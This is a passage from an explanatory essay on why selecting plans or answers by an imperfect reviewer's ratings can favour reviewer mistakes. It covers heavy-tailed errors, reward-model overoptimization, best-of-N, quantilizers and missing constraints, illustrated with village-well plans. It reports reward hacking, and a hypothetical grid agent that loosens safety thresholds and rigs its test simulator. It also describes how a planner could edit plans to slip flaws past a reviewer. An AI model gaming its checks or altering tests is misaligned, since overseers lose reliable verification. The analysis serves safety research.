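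| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 24% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 34% |

For plans that only just pass, the reviewer with heavy-tailed errors is the better one. Up to a rating of about 2, a higher rating indicates a higher true value under both kinds of error. Beyond that, under heavy-tailed errors, a higher rating is increasingly a sign of a mistake in the review. The average true value peaks at about 1.5 for plans rated around 3 and falls to 0.4 for plans rated 10. Roughly one proposal in 900 gets a rating above 6, so a planner that searches a few thousand proposals will normally choose one of these. Comparing the two reviewers by their average error wouldn't reveal the problem, since the standard deviations are equal.

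The bad share among chosen plans approaches 50% in this example, which is the share among all proposals, so in the limit the choice is as good as one made without a reviewer. One commenter on the post by Thomas and Kwa finds the word "catastrophic" too strong for this, because the planner only ends up where it started. The authors reply that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an ability it had. They add that a random plan from a very capable planner could be a disaster. If errors and values are independent, the bad share among chosen plans can't stay above the share among all proposals in this limit, but it can if the reviewer's large errors fall mainly on plans that are worse than average.

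The reassuring half of the result depends even more on independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the ratings are unbiased and no error has a heavy tail. True values again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rates all plans worth more than 1 or less than −1 perfectly, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre plans in between. A plan rated 6 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because plans truly worth 6 are so rare. However high the rating, the expected value of the chosen plan never gets far above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but for these distributions it is 1.) Removing the reviewer's errors on the best plans makes the outcome worse, because those plans no longer get the overestimates they need to compete with the mediocre ones.

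Thomas and Kwa apply their model to a case similar to plan review, in which people use an AI system they don't trust to write proposals for AI safety research and keep the ones that human judges rate highest. Since nobody knows how the true quality of such proposals is distributed, they recommend either ensuring that the judges' errors have a light tail or having a specific reason to expect that dependence between errors and quality will help. A commenter calls this close to no advice, because the model's assumptions are unlikely to hold, which leaves only the second option. Another objects that when a proposal is clever enough to manipulate its judges, their errors are nothing like independent random noise. Thomas and Kwa themselves call independence a strong assumption that real cases violate.

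A rating scale with a maximum, say 10 points, rules out extreme ratings, but it also removes the differences between the top plans' ratings. Once several plans have 10 points, the choice between them depends on chance or on the planner's own score.

### What happens with AI reviewers

Researchers have measured the effect on language models since 2022. The reviewer in these experiments is usually a reward model trained on examples of human preferences. To have a known true value for each answer, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true values. They trained other reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized answers against those models, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

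The gold rating first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the generator ordinarily produces. For best-of-N, this is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve they fitted for models that train on the ratings:

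gold rating = d(A − B ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

A and B are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where ln d = A/B − 1, and at 2.7 times that distance the whole gain is gone. According to Thomas and Kwa, the curve rose and fell at the same relative rate whether Gao and colleagues trained the model on the ratings or only used them to choose among its answers. The formula fits the data well but doesn't explain the fall. It is also incomplete, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

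Heavy-tailed errors would explain why the gold rating fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. In their most realistic test, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha rated 16,000 short texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The ratings looked roughly normal, and a targeted search for sequences with extreme ratings found none high enough to matter. With light-tailed, independent errors, the gold rating shouldn't have fallen. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on the true value, so that answers with very inflated ratings tend to have features that the gold model rates low. They inferred this from the ratings without measuring the errors, and 16,000 samples give little information about errors that occur once in a million answers. They also mention that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may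 have had heavy tails.

If they are right about the dependence, the fall is a more serious problem than the one the heavy-tail theorem describes. Under that theorem, search at worst loses what it gained, but with dependent errors the chosen answers can end up worse than one picked at random.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had several language models answer school mathematics problems from a collection called GSM8K, and used a reward model to pick the highest-rated of N answers to each problem. As N increased, the chosen answers' ratings kept rising, but the share that were correct first rose above that of a single attempt and then fell.

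They also prove that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold. They measure the reviewer's quality by its root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, which can be small even if a few rare answers get very wrong ratings. If a reviewer overrates one answer in 10,000 by 10 points and rates all the others perfectly, this error is only 0.1. A planner that looks at 10 answers will almost never find an overrated one, but a planner that looks at 10,000 has a 63% chance of finding one and will then usually choose it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that choices similarly concentrate on false approvals when the planner ranks approved answers by a separate score.

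No way of using the ratings avoids this loss entirely, and Huang and colleagues show that the unavoidable part grows as good answers become rarer. If the generator produces a particular good answer once in 100 attempts, in some cases every method of choosing falls short of that answer by at least 2.5 times the reviewer's typical error. If it produces the answer once in 10,000 attempts, the shortfall in such cases is at least 25 times the typical error, if the rating scale is long enough to allow it.

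A planner can avoid getting worse with more search. Huang and colleagues propose a method that picks an answer at random, with more weight on higher-rated ones, and limits how far the choice can stray from what the generator ordinarily produces. In their experiments, its accuracy levelled off where best-of-N's declined. With this method, the planner gives up some very rare answers that are excellent, because it can't tell them from the very rare errors.

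Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a simpler safeguard, an algorithm that finds when to stop searching. They call the rise and fall in true value an inevitable property of best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods. That can't be true for every kind of error, because with independent normal errors the true value of the top answer keeps rising as the search continues. Their algorithm therefore requires information about how a particular reviewer's errors behave. Setting a fixed limit on N requires the same information, because the limit should be low for a reviewer with heavy-tailed errors and is unnecessary for one with independent normal errors.

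Ratings can also mislead a search before any plan is finished. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had models write solutions step by step while a reviewer rated the unfinished attempts and dropped all but the most promising. The same models also wrote complete solutions without guidance. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. With one solution per problem, guidance by one kind of reviewer raised the success rate on GSM8K by more than 20 percentage points. With 16 solutions, the unguided models had overtaken the guided ones, and with 32 they were about 5 points ahead.

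The reversal was stronger on harder problems. With 32 solutions, guidance by another kind of reviewer reduced performance by about 3 percentage points on the easiest level of the MATH collection and by 24 points on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the loss there rose to 33 points. In 77% to 89% of the guided searches that failed, the generator had produced at least one promising start at every step, but at some step the reviewer had rated all the promising starts too low to keep. This is a different failure from the optimizer's curse, because the planner loses good plans to false rejections even if inflated ratings never lead it to pick a bad one.

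Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested small models on problems that the best current systems solve almost without error. We therefore can't use the value of N at which their curves turned down to predict how large N could get before a stronger reviewer's choices became worse.

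## How fast the bad share grows when the planner takes its favourite

In this section, N is the number of approved plans. Suppose the planner ranks them by its own score, such as cost or expected benefit, and carries out the top one. Each plan is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, so ε is both the bad share among approved plans and the risk of a random pick. In the running example, ε is 1%.

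N can be very large even if the reviewer is a person with little time. A planner can generate a million proposals, rank them privately, and submit them from the top down until one passes. It ends up with the same plan it would have chosen from the approved ones if the reviewer had judged all million.

### The best and worst cases

At best, the planner avoids bad plans whenever it can. It then carries out one only if all N approved plans are bad, which has probability ε^N. At worst, it prefers bad plans and carries one out whenever at least one has passed. So, whatever the planner's score is,

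ε^N ≤ chance that the chosen plan is bad ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^N

When 1% of approved plans are bad (ε = 1%), the upper limit on the chance that the planner's favourite is bad is 9.6% with 10 approved plans, 63% with 100 and over 99.9% with 1,000. The lower limit is practically zero in all three cases. More search can therefore lead to very good or very bad results, depending on which plans the planner prefers.

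The upper limit is useful when N is small, because it doesn't depend on the planner's score. When N is much smaller than 1/ε, the limit is close to Nε. If only one approved plan in 10,000 is bad, a planner that chooses among 10 carries out a bad one at most 0.1% of the time, even if it always prefers bad plans. The limit reaches one half when N is about 0.7/ε, or 69 plans for ε = 1%.

### Limiting how far the choice departs from chance

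A similar limit holds for other ways of choosing. A random choice gives each of the N approved plans a chance of 1/N. If the planner's method gives no plan more than K times that chance, the bad plans get at most K times their share of the approved plans, so the chance of carrying out a bad plan is at most Kε. Taking the top plan can raise that plan's chance from 1/N to 1, so K equals N and the limit is Nε, slightly above the exact limit.

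Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this reasoning to design an alternative to picking the top option. Taylor's "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the options and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. Each option is then at most ten times as likely as under random choice, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the maximum is 100 times. If a bad plan counts as a harm of 1 and a good plan as 0, the limit on expected harm is Kε.

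With ε = 1%, a planner that picks at random from its top 10% carries out a bad plan at most 10% of the time, whether it looks at 100 plans or a million. The rate is exactly 10% if all the bad plans are in the top tenth. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method offers a better guarantee to someone who knows only the average hidden harm of the options.

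This guarantee requires the planner to pass over its highest-scoring plans, many of which may be good. Carey compared quantilizers with two alternatives on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot had to travel forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned forwards. A system that maximized this score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They did better than the maximizing systems on all three tasks, but there was only one task where any of them clearly beat a system that imitated all the demonstrations.

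How many of the top plans to include is a trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses this trade-off for an agent that explores a set of states, each showing a reward between 0 and 1, and then settles in one picked at random from those showing at least a certain reward. At most 0.1% of the states show a false reward. A lower cutoff admits more states with true rewards, which makes the agent less likely to pick a false one, but it also admits states that are worth less. With the best cutoff, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the possible reward of 1, provided that states with high rewards are common enough. Two other agents in the paper can lose almost all of it.

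Limiting the average departure from random choice is a weaker safeguard than limiting the departure for every plan. Researchers often measure the average by KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the planner's pick is than it would be under random choice. Kwa and colleagues show that a limit on KL divergence does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. The difference matters even when plans are simply good or bad. Suppose random choice would pick a bad plan 1% of the time. If the planner makes no plan more than 10 times as likely as under random choice, the KL divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.3, and the bad share is at most 10%. But a planner limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 can carry out a bad plan 64% of the time, by making bad plans 64 times as likely and good ones about a third as likely.

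Taking the top of N plans also keeps the KL divergence fairly low, since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that it still grows, and a longer search is more likely to find a rare flaw.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Even the simplest kind of repetition weakens their guarantee, because a planner with a 10% risk of a bad plan on each of 20 independent choices has an 88% chance of carrying out at least one.

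### Bad plans among the highest scores

To find out where the result falls between the limits, we need to know how the scores of good and bad plans are distributed. Let G(x) be the density of good plans at score x, and B(x) the density of bad ones. Among approved plans with a score of x,

bad share at x = ε B(x) / (ε B(x) + (1 − ε) G(x))

If the top plan has a score of x, its chance of being bad is the share of bad plans among approved plans with that score. As the number of approved plans, N, grows, the top score moves towards the upper end of the scale. The chance of carrying out a bad plan therefore approaches the share of bad plans among the very highest scores, if that share settles at some value. Iyengar proves this for a system that submits the answer its reviewer scores highest. The proof works for any score, so it also covers a planner that ranks approved plans by its own score.

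When scores are whole numbers, only the top grade matters once the planner searches enough plans. Suppose a planner grades water projects from 1 to 10 and picks at random among those with the highest grade. If 1% of plans are bad, and 10% of bad plans and 2% of good plans get a 10, then about 4.8% of the plans with a 10 are bad. As the planner searches more plans, the bad share among its choices approaches 4.8%, and further search makes no difference once it reliably finds a 10.

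Taking the top-scoring plan is safer than picking an approved plan at random if bad plans are rarer among the highest scores than among all approved plans, and riskier if they are more common there. Iyengar found both cases with the same scoring method, which combines the scores of several AI reviewers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when the system relied on the verdicts of AI judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when the system relied on a single judge's verdict.

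A far wider search can also find better plans. In drug discovery, "docking" programs calculate how well a molecule fits a protein, and chemists then test the top-scoring molecules in the laboratory. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search through 7 million molecules with one through 2.6 billion. The larger search found molecules with better scores, and a larger fraction of its top-scoring molecules bound to the protein. The chemists had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, so the comparison is rough, but they report the same pattern in earlier studies. Unlike a docking score, which is meant to predict binding, a planner's score may have little to do with what makes a plan bad.

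### An example with exponential scores

Suppose the scores of good plans follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each additional point then cuts the number of plans that reach a score by a factor of about 2.7. Bad plans also have exponential scores, but with a mean of 2, so each additional point cuts their number by a factor of only about 1.6. The chance that the top plan is bad is exactly

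Nε ∫₀¹ (1 − εu − (1 − ε)u²)^(N−1) du

Here u is the fraction of bad plans that score above a given level, and u² is the fraction of good plans that do. The term in brackets is the chance that another plan scores below that level. For the top plan to be bad, one of the N plans must be bad and the other N − 1 must score below it. For large N, the integral is close to

√π · z · exp(z²) · erfc(z), with z = ε√N / (2√(1 − ε))

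where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard function for the tail of the normal distribution. With ε = 1%, the chance is about 3% for 10 approved plans, 8% for 100, 55% for 10,000 and 98% for a million. At N = 100, each bad plan is about nine times as likely to come out on top as each good one, close to the factor of ten assumed in the running example. At N = 10,000, it is about 120 times as likely.

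As long as the chance of carrying out a bad plan is small, it is roughly 0.89 × ε√N, where N is the number of plans the planner looks at. A planner that looks at 100 times as many plans is then about ten times as likely to carry out a bad one. The chance grows more slowly than in the worst case, where it is proportional to N, because most of the bad plans have unremarkable scores.

We can check the figure for 10,000 plans by comparing the best plan of each kind. The highest score averages 9.8 among the roughly 9,900 good plans and 10.4 among the 100 bad ones. The bad plans have caught up despite being outnumbered 99 to 1 because their highest score rises twice as fast with their number. They catch up when N is about 1/ε², so it would take about a million plans if only 0.1% of approved plans were bad.

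The result depends strongly on the gap between the two means. If bad plans have a mean of m instead of 2, with m greater than 1, the chance that the planner's favourite is bad at first grows like N^(1 − 1/m), and bad plans catch up when N is about ε^(−m/(m − 1)). With ε = 1%, they catch up at about 1,000 plans for m = 3 and about a million for m = 1.5. For m = 1.1, they catch up at about 10²² plans, and even with a million plans the chance is only about 3%.

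The next table compares the example with three others. In the second row, good and bad plans both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but bad plans score one standard deviation higher on average. In the third, the score has nothing to do with whether a plan is bad. In the fourth, bad plans have exponential scores with a mean of 1/2, and the chance of choosing one is about 2ε/N.

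| Scores | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, bad plans' mean twice as high | 3% | 8% | 55% | 98% |
| Normal, bad plans one standard deviation higher | 3% | 8% | 24% | 48% |
| Unrelated to badness | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Exponential, bad plans' mean half as high | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 0.000002% |
| Upper limit for any scores | 9.6% | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

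Every row has the same reviewer and the same ε. If the planner picks its favourite from a million approved plans, the bad share can go from this reviewer's 1% to almost anything, depending on how the planner scores plans.

### Why the tails matter more than the averages

In the first two rows, the good plans' scores have the same standard deviation, and bad plans score higher by that amount on average. The results are almost the same up to 100 plans and then diverge. Each additional point multiplies the ratio of bad to good plans by 2.7 with normal scores and by 1.6 with exponential scores. But normal scores rarely get very high. The top score among good plans averages 2.5 for 100 plans and only 4.9 for a million. With exponential scores, it rises from 5.2 to 14.4, so the ratio grows over many more points.

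A planner's choice depends only on how the plans rank, so we can also describe these cases without mentioning the distributions' shapes. In the first row, one bad plan in 100 reaches the score that one good plan in 10,000 reaches. In the second row, about one bad plan in 300 does, and in the fourth, one in 100 million does.

Even when bad plans have the higher average score, adding more approved plans can make the planner less likely to choose one. Suppose good plans have exponential scores with a mean of 1, as before, and the scores of bad plans are spread evenly between 1 and 3. The bad plans' mean is 2, the same as in the first row of the table, and with 10 approved plans the chance of choosing a bad one is also about 3%. With 100 plans, the chance is only 0.05%, because the planner almost always finds a good plan that scores above 3, the maximum for a bad plan.

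The opposite can happen when bad plans score lower on average but vary more. Suppose the scores of good plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of bad plans with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Choosing the highest-scoring plan seems to help at first, since the chance of picking a bad one falls from 1% to 0.6% with 10 approved plans. But that chance rises to 1.2% with 100 plans, 7% with 10,000 and about 40% with a million. Nine out of ten plans that score 6 are bad.

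Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, prove that when both kinds of scores are normal, the kind with the larger spread always wins in the end, whatever the averages are. They estimate that wrong answers catch up with right ones when N is about

exp((difference between the means)² / (2 × (difference between the standard deviations)²))

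For the last example, the formula gives only about 7 because it leaves out how rare bad plans are. This made little difference in the experiments by Yano and colleagues, but it matters a great deal when only 1% of plans are bad. A more complete version of their equation that includes this rarity gives about 330,000, which is the right order of magnitude but somewhat low, since bad plans win only about 40% of the time at a million.

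Yano and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real scores. They had six reward models rate 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher ratings on average, but the ratings of wrong answers often varied more. When both are true, choosing answers by score can seem to help in a short search but do harm in a long one.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for such reversals. As N grows, the bad share among chosen plans changes direction at most as often as the bad share at x does as x rises from the lowest score to the highest. If bad plans become steadily more common at higher scores, as in the first two rows of the table, more search always raises the chance of choosing one. In the example with a larger spread, the bad share first falls and then rises with the score, so the bad share among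 chosen plans can change direction only once as N grows.

In one experiment, a reward model rated answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions. It still rated a right answer above a wrong one 58% of the time. But the share of right answers was about 3 percentage points lower among its top 1% of ratings than among all answers. The accuracy of the top-rated answer out of N peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256.

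Such failures were rare in a broader test. Gui and colleagues used public ratings by 13 reward models on five kinds of tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, right answers were at least as common among the top-rated eighth of answers as among all answers. The six exceptions all involved short programming tasks. In three of these, choosing by rating was always worse than choosing at random, and the worst lost 17 percentage points by N = 32.

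When the planner's score is itself an estimate of correctness, these results are fairly reassuring about the argument's third premise, that the planner's choice leans towards plans that passed by mistake. They also show that averages can be informative, since how often a reward model rated a right answer above a wrong one predicted the failures about as well as a measure based on only the top ratings.

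### What a short test can miss

Neither measure is much use for predicting the bad share in searches far longer than the test. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scores differ only in how common bad plans are within the top fraction δ of the ranking, the bad shares among the plans they select differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With N = 32 answers per question, a change in the top 0.1% can therefore shift the bad share by at most about 3 percentage points.

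Suppose that 1% of approved plans are bad, and that one in 100 of these bad plans outscores every good plan while the rest score no differently from good ones. The high-scoring bad plans then make up only 0.01% of approved plans. In a test where the planner takes the highest-scoring of 10 approved plans, 1.1% of its choices would be bad, which is almost impossible to tell from 1%. With 100 plans per choice the share is 2%, and with 10,000 it is 64%.

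Assuming a particular shape for the tail doesn't solve the problem. Iyengar tried to predict how often the top-scoring of several software patches would fix the reported issue, using a smaller sample of patches whose results were known. The prediction was 5 percentage points too high with the measured tails of the scores and 7 points too low with normal tails. The search covered at most 16 patches per issue, and the tail matters much more when a planner considers thousands.

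Predicting the result of a long search from a short test requires some reason to believe that the highest-scoring plans will be good, or that they will be bad. Which is more likely depends on what the planner's score rewards and what the reviewer tends to overlook.

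## Whether the planner's favourites are likely to be the reviewer's mistakes

The third premise, that the planner's choice leans towards plans that passed by mistake, can be true of one planner and false of another, even if they have the same reviewer. Suppose the reviewer of a plan for several thousand village wells checks the drilling, the water quality and the number of households served, but nobody asks who will replace worn seals and broken rods after the wells open. A typical approved plan costs $10 million. Leaving out maintenance saves $2 million, but the pumps then fail after about three years. A plan without maintenance counts as bad because a reviewer who understood this would reject it.

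### What the planner wants from the reviewer

Some planners aim for the reviewer's rating itself, so they gain from any error that raises it, whether or not the error helps anyone get water. If the rating depends on low cost and a polished design, such a planner will spend nothing on maintenance and a lot on polish. If the reviewer only answers yes or no, the planner only needs to pass, so it has no reason to prefer a bad plan to a good one that is equally sure to be approved.

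Other planners have a task of their own, such as keeping costs down, and treat approval as a condition. A cost-minimizing planner picks the cheapest plan that passes, however highly the reviewer rates it. It gains from a reviewer's mistake only if the mistake lets through a cheaper plan.

A planner may also share the reviewer's aims. If it wants the villagers to have clean water, it will pay for maintenance even when nobody checks, because a broken pump delivers no water.

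*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit an AI model that checks it if the checker's output serves as the system's training signal, and less likely if the system pursues a goal largely independent of that output. A cost-minimizing planner fits neither description well. Its goal is unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, but it can't build anything without approval, so it still has an incentive to look for plans that pass when they shouldn't. Its chance of finding them also depends on its abilities and the computing power available to it.

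### A blind spot as a missing constraint

Reviewers mostly forbid things that somebody would otherwise be tempted to do. A district whose planner minimizes cost needs a rule against skipping water tests, but it doesn't need one against paying twice the market price for pumps. Forbidden actions are therefore often useful for the planner's task. Where the reviewer has a blind spot, one of these constraints is missing, so the planner can score higher than the constraint would have allowed.

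Part of this argument is mathematical. Removing a constraint can't lower the best score a planner can reach, since every plan it could choose before is still available. It raises the best score if the constraint was binding, meaning that the planner could do better by breaking it. If the cheapest sound plan for the wells costs $6 million, and the reviewer would also approve the same plan without maintenance for $4 million, a planner that finds the cheapest plan the reviewer would approve is certain to choose a bad one.

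The argument doesn't apply to every blind spot. Suppose the reviewer also fails to notice lead in the paint on the pumps. If leaded paint costs more than safe paint, a cost-minimizing planner never buys it, and the oversight does no harm. If it costs less, the planner uses it on every pump. Many other flaws are miscalculations that nobody would be tempted to make. A cost-minimizing planner still favours plans whose miscalculations make them look cheaper, but this is due to the optimizer's curse, not a missing constraint.

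*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar case in which an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for having few outages and for passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes, and the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be much less dangerous, because it would have trouble getting even one change accepted. The example is hypothetical, though the paper compares it to reports of programming agents that altered the tests meant to check their work.

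### Attributes that nobody counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the missing-constraint argument a mathematical form. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. An AI agent maximizes an objective that rises with only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so the agent can't raise every attribute indefinitely, and each attribute has a minimum value.

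Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum there. If one of the missing attributes were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the objective. That would improve the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state isn't necessarily bad. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Formally, the first condition is that for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact, which here means closed and bounded. This condition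 is also necessary. Without it, an agent can push some incomplete objective to its maximum while the person's utility keeps returning to a fixed level or higher.

One of their examples is a content recommendation system. The person cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a utility of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are equal. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero, so somebody who stopped watching before the fall would conclude that the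 objective works well.

The model has no reviewer, but we can add one by letting each check set a minimum for the attribute it covers. By the same reasoning, a cost-minimizing planner that searches thoroughly enough then digs exactly as many wells as the reviewer requires, with water that just meets the standard, and spends nothing on maintenance. An attribute falls to its natural minimum only if both the planner's score and the reviewer's checks omit it. The loss is limited in this case because maintenance spending can't fall below zero, but the district still ends up with thousands of broken pumps.

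Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the harm. If the agent has to keep every attribute missing from its objective at its starting level, and the objective gives the other attributes the same value the person does, each gain in the objective is a real gain in utility. For the wells, a rule could keep the maintenance budget at its current level unless the reviewer explicitly agrees to change it. Such a rule protects maintenance even if nobody remembers why it matters. But somebody has to list everything worth protecting, or find a way to limit the agent's side effects in general, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard.

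The other remedy is to change the objective as the work proceeds. If the agent might do any amount of damage for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. If it lowers one attribute only to raise another that its objective includes, the person can give it an objective consisting of the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and replace that objective before the agent has gone too far. A district could do something similar by approving a few hundred wells at a time. When the first pumps broke down in the third year, the reviewer would add maintenance to the checks. The same schedule would have done little about the arsenic in Bangladesh, because all the wells would have been in use before the first skin lesions appeared.

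### Good plans may be far more numerous

Bad plans may be too rare among the approved ones to matter, even if each has an advantage. To test this on the wells, suppose that costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1 million, around an average of $10 million for sound plans and $8 million for plans without maintenance. The planner picks the cheapest approved plan.

| Share of approved plans without maintenance | Chance of choosing one, 10 approved plans | 100 approved plans | 10,000 approved plans |
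|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 27% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 4% |

The objection is strong here. If only one approved plan in 10,000 leaves out maintenance, even a planner that compares 10,000 of them will usually build wells that last.

But these figures are for a planner that draws complete plans at random and compares them. A capable planner can also improve the plans it has. Suppose it takes its cheapest sound plan, which has 40 items in its budget, and submits 40 new versions, each with one item deleted. The reviewer rejects the versions without pumps, without drilling and so on, but passes the one without maintenance. The planner now has a plan that is $2 million cheaper than its previous best, after only 40 extra proposals, however rarely its original drafts left out maintenance. It has made the same exchange as the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem,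 which gives up something that doesn't count to get something that does. The greater number of good plans therefore protects much less against a planner that edits plans than against one that only samples them. A reviewer who sees all 40 versions might become suspicious, but a planner that can predict the verdicts would submit only one.

Marklund and colleagues give another reason why counting plans can be misleading. In a simplified version of their model, a random policy (the agent's rule for how to act) is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. Suppose 99% of policies are safe but only 1% of outcomes are. An agent that acts at random is safe 99% of the time, but one that fully optimizes an objective unrelated to what people want is safe only 1% of the time, because it ends up, in effect, with a random outcome among those it can reach. In their example, a humanoid robot given random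 control signals falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world until it was unrecognizable.

A planner whose objective is roughly right should do better than one with a random objective. Marklund and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay safe:

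information needed ≥ D/p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent would achieve with a random objective. They call the required amount prohibitive because specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes, and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first proved impossible.

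The limit can also be low. If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and a random objective yields 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The limit is then 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The limit reaches terabytes for a single safe outcome only if such outcomes are extremely rare.

The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. That isn't true of the wells, because a reviewer who has seen pumps fail for lack of maintenance can reject every plan that leaves out maintenance, however much the plans differ in other ways. An extended version of the theorem allows this kind of learning within groups of similar outcomes, but not from one group to another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that people can usually fix any particular failure once they have identified it, but they worry that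 there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### Hiding a flaw can cost more than it saves

A planner may also have to spend money making a bad plan look sound. Suppose the reviewer asks for a maintenance contract, a list of spare parts and the names of the mechanics. A planner that wants to save $2 million by leaving out maintenance then has to produce convincing substitutes. If they cost $0.5 million, the bad plan still saves $1.5 million and the planner still leans towards bad plans. If they cost $2.2 million, bad plans are on average $0.2 million more expensive than good ones. If 1% of approved plans are bad, the chance that the cheapest of 10,000 is bad then drops to about 0.5%, compared with 1% for a random pick.

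A reviewer can therefore make the planner's choice safer without catching every fake, as long as faking the work is harder than doing it. Calling a few of the mechanics at random might be enough. But this objection applies only to what the reviewer checks. In the original example, nobody asks about maintenance, so the planner can leave it out without having to hide anything. Deception may also be easy for an AI planner if the evidence consists of documents, since it can write a convincing fake contract as easily as a real one. Wages paid to mechanics and parts in a warehouse are harder to fake.

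### Considering only a few plans

People rarely compare thousands of plans, and an AI planner might not either. If it looks at three approved plans and 1% of approved plans are bad, it has at most a 3% chance of choosing a bad one, whatever its preferences.

The low figure depends on where the three plans come from. A planner that learned from plans by well-run water utilities will include maintenance in nearly all of its own. If it learned from the cheapest projects of the past decade, perhaps 40% of its plans will leave maintenance out. The chance that at least one of three does so is then 78%, and a plan that does will usually be the cheapest. The planner might also write 10,000 drafts for each plan it presents and keep only the cheapest one that it predicts will pass. The three plans would then come from a search through 30,000 drafts.

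Staying close to plans that people have already tried offers some protection, because somebody has seen how they turned out. It also gives up part of a capable planner's value, since the planner's best ideas may be ones that nobody has tried. Marklund and colleagues prove that a compromise exists, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information an objective can contain about people's preferences, some objective, optimized to a limited degree, does better than acting without any information. This requires only that the best policies available without information sometimes differ in how well they turn out. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right degree of optimization, and too much can still be disastrous.

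### Planners that want to avoid mistakes

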